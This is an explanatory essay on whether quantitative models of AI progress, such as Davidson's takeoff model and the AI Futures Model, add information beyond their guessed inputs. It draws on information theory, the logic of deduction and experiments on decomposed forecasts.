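# Do quantitative models of AI progress tell us more than the guesses put into them?

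## What the models are and what is in dispute

AI forecasting models are sets of equations for estimating when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading laboratory, and how fast it will improve after that. The best-known come from a few small groups: the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the research institute Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The models produce dates and probabilities, and forecasters draw large conclusions from them. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, and they called for a pause or a marked slowdown in frontier development on that basis. Twelve days later, Tadepalli replied in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*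 that people were changing their minds too quickly.

Quantitative models of AI progress need many numbers that nobody can measure. The modeller estimates these numbers, partly from data and often by judgment, and uses them to calculate a date. People disagree about whether they can learn more from that date than from the estimates themselves.

### Distance, speed and feedback

A very small example shows the parts of a model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post that introduces a much larger model, includes a forecast based on revenue alone. Frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. Suppose that AI has "arrived" when this revenue reaches $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which would take about six years at that rate, so the forecast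 is the end of 2031.

An input is anything the modeller supplies. In this example, the inputs are the starting revenue, the growth rate, the $100 trillion threshold and the equation. An input can also be a probability distribution or a fixed constant. The type of equation is called the functional form. Here it is exponential, meaning that revenue grows by the same factor every year. The forecasters point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. A logistic curve, which climbs like an exponential at first and then flattens, could match the same revenue figures up to 2025 and never reach $100 trillion.

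The larger models mostly work with quantities closer to what AI can do, and three of these come up constantly.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one arithmetic operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A laboratory can raise its effective compute by spending more, getting more computation per dollar or finding better algorithms. Davidson multiplies these three factors, so their growth rates add.

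Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The usual version, from the evaluation group METR, uses software tasks and a 50% success rate (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If a system succeeds half the time on jobs that take a skilled programmer two hours, its horizon is two hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 the newest models had reached about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Time horizon is about the best-measured input in the field, but the standard calculation still assumes that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going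 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human work. A programmer who uses AI to finish two days' work in one has an uplift of 2. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extends the trend in coding uplift to predict when AI will do all of a laboratory's coding. This requires today's value, which is hard to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, had a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The Anthropic staff probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo settled on 2.

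Once a quantity is chosen, nearly all of these models divide an estimate of how far AI is from the milestone by an estimate of how fast it is approaching. They then adjust for progress speeding up as AI takes over some of the research. Davidson's report is a good example because it gives the answer at each stage.

Davidson estimated how long "takeoff" would last, defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the later system would need 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute in training as the earlier one. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last about eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment, which included bottlenecks, raised the estimate to about twelve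 years. But as effective compute rises, AI does more of the work in chip design, algorithm research and the wider economy, which speeds up research and provides more money for training runs. Including this feedback lowered the estimate to about five years.

So far, every input has been a single number. A Monte Carlo simulation instead runs the model many times, picking the inputs at random from ranges the modeller has chosen, and the spread of the answers represents the modeller's uncertainty. Davidson's simulation gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The ranges are themselves inputs, so any errors in them affect these results. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to account for things the model leaves out, such as delays in deploying new systems, keeping the median at three years but widening the 10th-to-90th percentile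 range to between 0.3 and 20 years. Forecasters in this field commonly make such corrections to produce their all-things-considered forecasts.

### The main families

The oldest family of models uses the human brain to estimate how far AI has to go. Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimates how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a brain, and then when somebody will be able to afford it.

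A later family of models keeps that starting point and adds feedback from automation. One of them is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which produced the figures above. It uses an idea from growth economics, that progress in chips and algorithms responds to research effort with diminishing returns, and it lets AI supply part of that effort. Davidson used the same probability distribution as Bio Anchors for the computation needed to train human-level AI, but got a median arrival year of 2043 instead of 2053. Since the guess about the most uncertain number was the same, the ten-year difference came from changes to the rest of the model, which included a higher ceiling on spending, help from AI in research, and more use of computation for running AI systems. The AI Futures Project reports that both computation and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with the newer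 data the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the feedback inside a model of the whole economy. One module turns investment into effective compute. Another uses effective compute to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can do and the digital labour available for them. A third turns automated work into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the value society gets from consumption over time. Epoch built the model to explore scenarios, and users can change the main settings on a website. It omits the supply and quality of training data and represents all algorithmic progress with one number. According to the AI Futures Project, human-level AI arrives in 2034 under the model's median settings.

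The newest family of models extends a benchmark trend instead of relying on a comparison with the brain. The timelines model that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and its successor, the AI Futures Model, both use METR's time horizons. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, explained on the podcast AXRP (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the core of the earlier model was predicting how the time horizon will grow and what time horizon amounts to full automation of coding.

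### Guesses, and what calculation might do for them

METR has measured how the horizon has grown, but there are no comparable measurements of the horizon that would suffice. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years, a range of more than a thousandfold. According to the post, only some of the model's values have data behind them, and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Davidson likewise described the four orders of magnitude as a guess "weakly informed by evidence", and said anything from one to eight seemed plausible.

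Critics take such admissions at face value. They argue that multiplying invented numbers together yields another invented number, and that a chart with percentiles only makes it look like a finding. The modeller also has wide freedom to choose which factors to include. The promoters and opponents of a railway, for example, can each produce a budget that favours their side, and a citizen who is no expert in traffic has little hope of spotting the errors in either. They conclude that a model without broad expert support should get very little weight.

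Tadepalli's objection is narrower and therefore harder to dismiss. The AI Futures Model treats the step from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as one more milestone of AI research. Many people who expect slow progress reject this assumption. They think other things will hold AI back at that point, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI. Evidence that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic does not test the model's assumption, but it still brings both of the projected milestones closer.

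Defenders of the models argue that they improve on unaided judgment, not that running a guess through a computer turns it into data. Anyone with an opinion on when AI will automate research has already weighed dozens of considerations. The AI Futures Project argues that a model makes this weighing explicit, so readers can change any number they disagree with. Its forecasters find it hard to combine so many considerations in their heads, and they have found that modelling shows them which arguments deserve the most attention. Their best guess is that forecasts from quantitative trends have a better record than intuition alone.

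They also have an example of forecasters changing their minds because of their model. While rebuilding the *AI 2027* model, they noticed they had unintentionally assumed that software research never gets harder as it goes on. Their median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because they corrected this and made other repairs to how the model handled AI's help with research. The improvements to the model changed their views more than the new data did. A critic could reply that if repairs to the equations move the date by years, the earlier date depended a good deal on faulty equations. Both points seem correct. The forecasters learned something about their own reasoning, but this does not show that either date was a good forecast.

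"Adding information" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test, which follows below.

One way a model could tell us more is by being more accurate, so that its forecast is closer to what happens than the same person's unaided guess would have been. Most readers of a forecast care most about accuracy, but for AI it is the hardest to establish because the most important milestones haven't happened yet. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments on other forecasting questions and from older models in fields such as energy.

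Another is coherence, meaning that the modeller's beliefs stop contradicting one another. In Davidson's simulation, for example, if human-level AI needs only a little more effective compute than today's systems, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them cannot be enormous, because that gap is part of the total increase. Ruling out the impossible combinations cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, and the median takeoff from five years to four, without any new facts about AI. A looser kind of coherence appeared in August 2026, when Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for three separate methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, without working out what dates they implied. The three dates were close together, which he took as some reason for more confidence. It is a modest reason, because he made all the guesses himself and, according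 to a footnote to the post, a subconscious pull towards existing views may have shaped them.

A model can also show which inputs matter. Davidson's shorter summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives a probability of about 25% to a takeoff of less than a year, assuming a median requirement of 10^36 operations to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is lowered to about 10^31, the probability rises to 40%. This comparison shows that the training requirement is worth arguing about, even to a reader who believes neither percentage.

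Finally, a model can yield predictions that people can check long before the main event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Model faced a harsher check within three months of its August 2026 forecasts. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Lifland and colleagues used this estimate to calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. They looked for the fault in both the model's parameter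 values and its equations but reached no firm conclusion.

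## Whether working out the consequences of a guess can tell you anything new

Information theory contains a theorem that seems to prove the critics right. Let W stand for the state of the world, including the date on which AI will take over all coding. Let X stand for everything the modeller puts into a model, and Y for the date that comes out. The mutual information between X and W, written I(X; W), is the average amount by which learning X reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about W. By the data processing inequality, if someone works out Y from X without looking at the world again, then

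I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing evidence cannot make it more informative. Anyone who has X can compute Y, so Y removes no uncertainty that X leaves behind. X and Y together therefore contain exactly as much information as X alone, and Y by itself cannot contain more than the pair.

Running the model ten thousand times adds no information about the future, because the inequality also covers processing that is partly random, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a smoother picture of the ranges the modeller chose, but none of its runs is an observation of the future. Clever equations don't add information either, because equations are inputs and belong in X. Most models lose information. Seven doublings of 8 months each take 56 months, and so do fourteen doublings of 4 months each, so a reader who sees only "56 months" can't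 recover what the modeller believed.

The theorem shows only that a model's output is worth no more than its inputs, which may be worth a fair amount if some of them come from measurements. This is a weaker criticism than the critics' complaint about invented numbers, made in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*. The sceptic's best claim is therefore that the output is redundant, because anyone who has the inputs already has everything the output could offer.

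Philosophers have long argued about the same claim in logic. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote Carl Hempel, who wrote in 1945 that no mathematical proof goes "by one iota beyond the information already contained in the initial assumptions". On the standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possible worlds it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out only worlds that the premises already ruled out, so it adds no information, and neither does any of mathematics. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, since people plainly do learn from proofs in some sense. Hempel did allow that a theorem can be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that it followed. He meant this as a small concession, but the dispute about forecasting is mostly over whether people learn anything from their models.

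### Four beliefs that cannot all be true

Suppose somebody believes that AI can now complete coding tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of task it can handle will keep doubling every 7 months. They also believe that AI will be able to do all coding once it can handle tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that it won't be able to do all coding for at least 15 years.

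None of these sounds foolish, and the first two are close to what METR measured in early 2025. But going from 1 hour to 167 takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings, and 7.4 doublings at 7 months each take about 52 months. The fourth belief requires at least 180. (With the figures that Faisal reports for November 2026, a working week and a doubling every 3.6 months, the same sum gives between seven and eight months.)

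The four beliefs still conflict when the person is unsure of them. If the person is 90% confident in each of the first three, the chance that at least one of those is wrong is at most 30%, however the errors are related. The person must then be at least 70% confident that all three are right and that the wait is about 52 months. That leaves at most 30% for a wait of 15 years or more, so being 90% confident in the fourth belief as well is a contradiction.

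The calculation shows what the person would have to accept to keep each belief, but not which belief to drop. To keep the 15 years by changing only the growth rate, they have to think the doubling time will average more than 24 months, over three times the figure they started with. To keep it by changing only the threshold, they have to set it at tasks that take about 55 million hours, or some 27,000 years of one person's work. To keep it by changing only the starting point, they have to think today's AI manages tasks of about a hundredth of a second, which nobody believes.

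Alternatively, the person may have meant that AI would have to manage month-long tasks first, not that those tasks would be enough. Then 52 months is the earliest possible date, which doesn't contradict "at least 15 years". But the person now has to explain what else is missing and why it will take another ten years, a question that didn't come up until somebody did the calculation.

A person who gives up the 15-year estimate may be giving up the only one of the four beliefs that was right. Consistent beliefs can all be false, and it takes experiments to find out whether people become more accurate when they make their beliefs consistent.

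### What the theorem assumes about the reasoner

The example is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the 52 months followed from the first three beliefs and an ideal observer would have known it. But such an observer, unlike a real person, has already worked out every consequence of their beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and ordinary probability theory assumes it.

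The assumption is hard to remove. If B follows from A, the rules of probability require B to be at least as probable as A, and anything provable must have probability 1 from the start. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that reasoners who respect these constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts. Yet mathematicians in 2017 had a good deal of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but no proof, so it was sensible for them to be fairly confident without being certain.

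In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz mentions a much more ordinary case, a customer who complains about the change but has in fact miscounted it. The person with the four beliefs is much like this customer, because they have the information but haven't worked out what the beliefs together imply. Schwarz cautions that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe only the complaint or the bad chess move, and a theorist then infers something about degrees of belief from it.

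Adding them up gives such a person what Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, calls surface information. A set of beliefs can seem to leave open possibilities that it actually rules out, and only reasoning can eliminate these. Surface information grows each time reasoning eliminates one of these merely apparent possibilities, whereas depth information ignores them and so is never changed by reasoning. A future in which the first three beliefs are true and coding automation still takes 15 years is a merely apparent possibility. Hintikka counts both quantities as factual information because both influence what an agent decides. That seems right here, since someone choosing a career based on the 15 years would have reason to reconsider.

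Hintikka's theory is too narrow to support the whole reply. Under it, only some arguments about relations between things yield new surface information, and only because the reasoner has to bring new individuals into the argument. Inferences that rely only on "and", "or" and "not" yield none, since a truth table can check them mechanically. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the table is useless in practice. It doubles in size with every additional statement, so 100 statements need more than 10³⁰ rows. No known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that if nobody could ever extract the information, it makes little sense to say that people who accept the premises already have it.

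D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade an inference by its use of temporary assumptions, which they call "virtual information". Some conclusions follow directly from the premises, while others require supposing something the premises don't include. For example, a forecaster might suppose that investment in AI keeps rising and derive some result, then suppose that it stalls and derive the same result, and conclude that the result holds either way. The more of these assumptions a proof has to nest inside one another, the deeper and more informative the inference. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) have since proposed a version that also covers statements about "all" and "some". None of this work was designed for forecasting, and the 52-month sum is about as shallow as a calculation can be. But the idea fits the common experience that people see one step ahead easily and lose track when several assumptions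 interact.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes because somebody has thought or calculated, without any new observation. His favourite example was chess, where the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, but a player's probability of winning rightly rises and falls as the analysis goes deeper.

Ian Hacking's 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" asked what rationality requires of such a player. The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Hacking argued that "whatever happens" should cover only the cases the person can so far recognise as possible. On this view, people can miss a remote consequence of their beliefs without being irrational, as long as they don't carry on unchanged after working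 it out. So the person with the four beliefs was not irrational before doing the sum, but would be if they still held all four afterwards.

*Logical Induction* (2016) turns the idea into an algorithm. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a long computation will output, and revises those probabilities as it goes. To test the algorithm, the paper treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. The algorithm passes if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. An algorithm that passes learns to predict many mathematical facts long before it could compute them. This is good evidence that uncertainty about one's own calculations can be legitimate. It is less useful as practical advice, because the guarantee concerns the long run and provides no rule for how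 far to revise a forecast after seeing one model's output.

### Measuring what a calculation adds

Computer scientists have also redefined information so that computation can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a set V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. They take the observer's average error in predicting W with the best method in V, first without seeing X and then with it. The usable information is the reduction:

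I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X)

Here H_V is the smallest average surprise that any method in V can achieve. If V contains every possible method, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the inequality can fail. Their example is an intercepted message in code. An observer with unlimited computing power could always decode it, so by Shannon's measure the coded and decoded texts contain equal information about the enemy's plans. An observer who can only read ordinary language gets almost no information from the coded text but a great deal from the decoded one.

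Xu and colleagues say that this invalidates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, describes the same effect more carefully, saying that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none. That description also suits forecasting better, since the person with the four beliefs learned a great deal from the 52 months about what those beliefs implied, but nothing about AI.

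However, a calculation doesn't have to produce anything useful. Finzi and colleagues make this point with a measure they call epiplexity. Among all the programs that run within some time limit, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program's length and the information needed to specify what it fails to predict. The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure a limited observer can learn. The remaining information is noise to that observer.

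In one experiment, researchers used very simple simulations in which a row of 64 cells, each on or off, was updated 48 times. A fixed rule set each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once, and there was little to learn. Under another, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under a third, they kept improving as they got more computing power, so there was a lot of structure to find. The three rules are equally short, and the simulations took the same amount of computation. Similarly, adding ten equations to a forecasting model might reveal something unexpected, or might only make the output harder to predict.

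### How far the reply goes

The most impressive example in this literature is AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level from only the rules. The rules fit on a page, but the trained program takes up megabytes, and chess players have learned from its games. If computation alone can produce new knowledge from the rules of chess, it may also be able to do so from the assumptions behind a forecast.

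Whatever AlphaZero finds out by playing itself is true of chess, because it plays by the exact rules. An equation for AI research may be wrong, so a forecaster who works out its consequences may not learn anything true about AI research. The blogger dynomight argues in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that a simulation is preferable to intuition when we understand the rules fairly well and their combined behaviour is too complicated to follow in one's head. Climate models meet both conditions. To predict the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2105, dynomight would trust a simulation less than a good forecaster who notes that the number has risen by nine in 80 years and adjusts from there.

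AI models fall between these cases. A model that extends a single trend has few hidden consequences, and dynomight sees the time-horizon part of the *AI 2027* forecast as roughly this kind of model. A model with feedback between chips, algorithms and spending has many, but its modeller is much less sure of the rules. The reply to the sceptic is therefore most convincing for models in the middle, which are complicated enough to surprise their modellers and simple enough for somebody else to check.

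Checking matters because a derivation can contain mistakes. In the example above, using the natural logarithm instead of base 2 gives 5.1 doublings and a wait of 36 months, which doesn't look wrong. In a large model, the mistake could be anywhere in the code or in an unintended assumption. The AI Futures Project moved its own dates by several years after rebuilding its equations.

An example with invented numbers shows how cautious this should make a forecaster. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that your beliefs really imply automation within five years. You build a model that has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and you think a faulty model would give a date within five years 40% of the time. If the model gives such a date, the chance that your beliefs really imply it rises from 10% to 55%. That is a big change, but it would be rash to treat the matter as settled before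 someone else has independently rebuilt the model.

The other difficulty is that a person's direct judgment may contain knowledge that the inputs leave out. The data processing inequality compares an output with the inputs it was calculated from, and the person in the example didn't calculate the 15 years from the other three beliefs. They based it on everything they knew, and the three numbers summarise only a small part of that. Perhaps they have worked in software for twenty years and seen how much of the job is finding out what a client wants, which no benchmark of well-defined tasks includes. If they replace 15 years with 52 months, they lose what that experience taught them. In the notation above, if J is the direct judgment, I(J; W) can be larger than I(Y; W).

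The same theorem applies to intuition too. A person's brain forms an intuition by processing what they have seen and read, so the intuition can't contain more information about the world than that material did. It may contain much less, if the guess of 15 years mostly reflects habit or the opinions of friends. The sceptic therefore can't use the inequality to prefer the unaided guess to the model, because which one has lost more information depends on the person and the model.

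It makes sense to ask for the reason behind the 15 years. If the person can state it, they can add it to the model, for instance as a chance that progress on well-defined tasks stops carrying over to real jobs. If they can't, they can still give the judgment some weight alongside the model's output, much as Davidson widened a simulated range by eye. dynomight used a more direct method and drew 50 plausible curves by hand on top of METR's data. Some curves bent downwards because dynomight thought companies might stop spending ever larger sums on training, a possibility that a model of the trend alone leaves out. dynomight then used the share of curves that had crossed a given line by each year as the probability of crossing it by then. The median date was 2032 for month-long tasks and 2037 for ten-year tasks.

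## Whether breaking a forecast into parts makes it more accurate

Nearly all AI forecasting models rely on decomposition, which means estimating the parts of a question separately and combining the estimates by a rule. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether this is more accurate than guessing the answer directly. They mostly used questions whose answers were in an almanac, so they could score the guesses immediately.

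### Guessing quantities with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five estimation questions. About half the students answered each question directly, and the rest estimated the parts of the answer. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The second group estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of film that was colour. The researchers measured errors as ratios, so answers five times too high and five times too low both scored 5.

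In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, working from parts was significantly better in nine and worse in only one. It helped most on the hardest questions, but the size of the gain varied widely between groups. In one group, the median direct guess at American tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, against 2.1 for the guesses built from parts. In the other two groups, the error fell only from a factor of 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7. Even a large improvement could leave a useless answer. When students guessed how many postcards a radio contest had received, working from parts cut the median error in one group from a factor of 831 to 148.

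Armstrong later narrowed the claim. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that the method helps mainly with huge, unfamiliar numbers, for which people have no intuition. The 1975 paper had misprinted the 66.5 million postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the error. MacGregor and Armstrong randomly assigned 280 people to estimate ten quantities either directly or from parts, and collected 1,078 estimates. The table gives the typical error for each quantity, again as a ratio.

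| Quantity | True value | Error, direct guess | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, bushels a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
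| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Breaking questions into parts improved the estimates of five of the six large quantities and worsened three of the four small ones. It did worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed about each part as widely as about the answer, so multiplying the parts only compounded the errors. Even for the population of the United States, which was one of the parts, the median guess was off by a factor of nearly 2.

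In a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor therefore advised using decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Armstrong and Green, citing the same review in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, report that decomposition reduced error by an average of 42% across the 1975 experiment and two similar ones. That average is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know whether a new question is more like the one about car accidents or the one about immigrants.

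People's confidence in estimating the parts is also a poor guide to whether a breakdown improves accuracy. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Some gave five points of a distribution for the quantity itself, and others did so for its parts, using either the researchers' breakdown or their own. Neither breakdown significantly affected the accuracy of the medians or the calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. Yet according to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had said that the parts were easier to estimate.

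The direction of the errors did change. Direct guesses tended to be too low, and many true values lay above the 99th percentile of the estimates. Guesses built from parts tended to be too high, and many true values fell below the 1st percentile. Someone who replaces a hunch with a model may therefore be replacing one bias with the opposite one.

MacGregor and Armstrong also compared people's confidence with their accuracy. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who worked from parts expected 33%, and 9% were. The second group was slightly less overconfident, but only because they expected fewer of their answers to be close.

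### How errors combine

The arithmetic explains much of this pattern. When an answer is a product of several parts, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add. Suppose there are n parts, each with a typical logarithmic error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the logarithm of the product is then

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

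Suppose a forecast is the product of three parts, each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3, which is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor rises to about 5.5. If all three parts share one bias, so that they are all too high or all too low by a factor of 2, the product is off by a factor of 8, which is only slightly better than the direct guess.

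Correlation between errors also reduces the number of parts a model can usefully have. If the errors are independent, a forecaster could multiply up to eleven such parts and still do no worse than the direct guess. The limit falls to four parts if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to three if the bias is fully shared.

The errors in the inputs to a model of AI progress probably share a bias. Someone who is impressed by current AI may choose fast growth, a low threshold for full automation and a large speed-up from AI's help with research, and each choice makes the forecast date earlier. For the same reason, the agreement between Kokotajlo's three dates was only weak evidence. Nobody can directly measure the correlation between these errors for an event that hasn't happened, but a modeller can reduce it by having different people estimate different inputs without seeing the resulting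 date.

Forecasts of single events need a different formula, because the answer is a probability. Suppose you want to know whether a bill will pass, and this depends partly on who wins an election. Writing A for the bill passing and B for the governing party winning,

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A | not B)

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how random errors in the parts affect the combined estimate. For example, suppose you estimate a bill's chances of passing by combining the probability that each candidate wins an election with the bill's chances under each winner. The election is a toss-up, and any probability you state has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points. If the bill's chances are 80% under one winner and 40% under the other, the combined estimate has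 an error of about 8 points, less than a direct guess would have, because averaging the two estimates of the bill's chances cancels some of their error. But if the chances are 95% and 5%, most of your error about the election carries over into the combined estimate, and its total error is about 11.5 points.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, had business students answer 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and through conditional probabilities, and repeated the questionnaire to see how much the answers varied. Answers reached through conditional probabilities were steadier and more accurate, which the researchers attributed to less random error and fewer extreme probabilities. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) models how the quality of estimates changes as a forecaster adds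 conditioning events. It finds cases where splitting always helps, cases where it never does, and cases where it helps only near the best number of conditioning events.

### Tests on real forecasts

Few controlled tests of decomposition have used real forecasts rather than almanac questions. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's. The successes they list all involved extending a series of past figures, for instance by estimating the effect of each special event separately. That isn't much like multiplying the probabilities of several steps. They wrote that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith". Competitors in forecasting tournaments are routinely advised to break questions down, but according to a comment under the post,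 nobody has run a randomised trial of that advice.

The newest trials use language models as the forecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of that year. They compared a plain prompt with 37 slight variations, such as adding an instruction to split the event into parts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

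Asking for a breakdown of the event worsened the score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate, which builds a number from rough guesses at its parts, worsened it by 0.008. Both differences could easily be chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it, worsened the score by 0.030, clearly more than chance. All three instructions also made the forecasts more extreme, whereas the students in the conditional-probability experiment had become less extreme. The average forecast was 13 points from 50% under the plain request and 17 to 20 points from it under these three. But these language models had little forecasting skill for any method to build on, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

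A later trial was more favourable to breaking forecasts into parts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about politics, markets, court cases and other current affairs in late 2025. On a subset of these questions, AI forecasters scored 0.132 when they worked through sub-questions and 0.141 when they didn't (lower is better), a statistically significant improvement.

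Bosse and colleagues describe the sub-questions as additional research effort, so the forecasters may have improved because they had more information. In that case, a second general search might have worked as well. The same doubt applies to people, who think about a topic for longer if they have to answer six questions about it. A fair trial would give forecasters with and without sub-questions equal time and equal access to evidence. The forum post proposes a version in which four people would make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

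### Lists of causes

The list of parts used to break down a forecast can also distort a judgment. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged on each branch, and put about 8% on the last one.

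Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it 14%. They largely overlooked the causes that the tree didn't list, and experienced car mechanics made the same mistake.

Modellers sometimes allow for what a model leaves out, as Davidson did for takeoff. This is better than making no allowance, but the fault-tree results suggest that people allow too little. It helps to first ask someone who hasn't seen the model to list obstacles.

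Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

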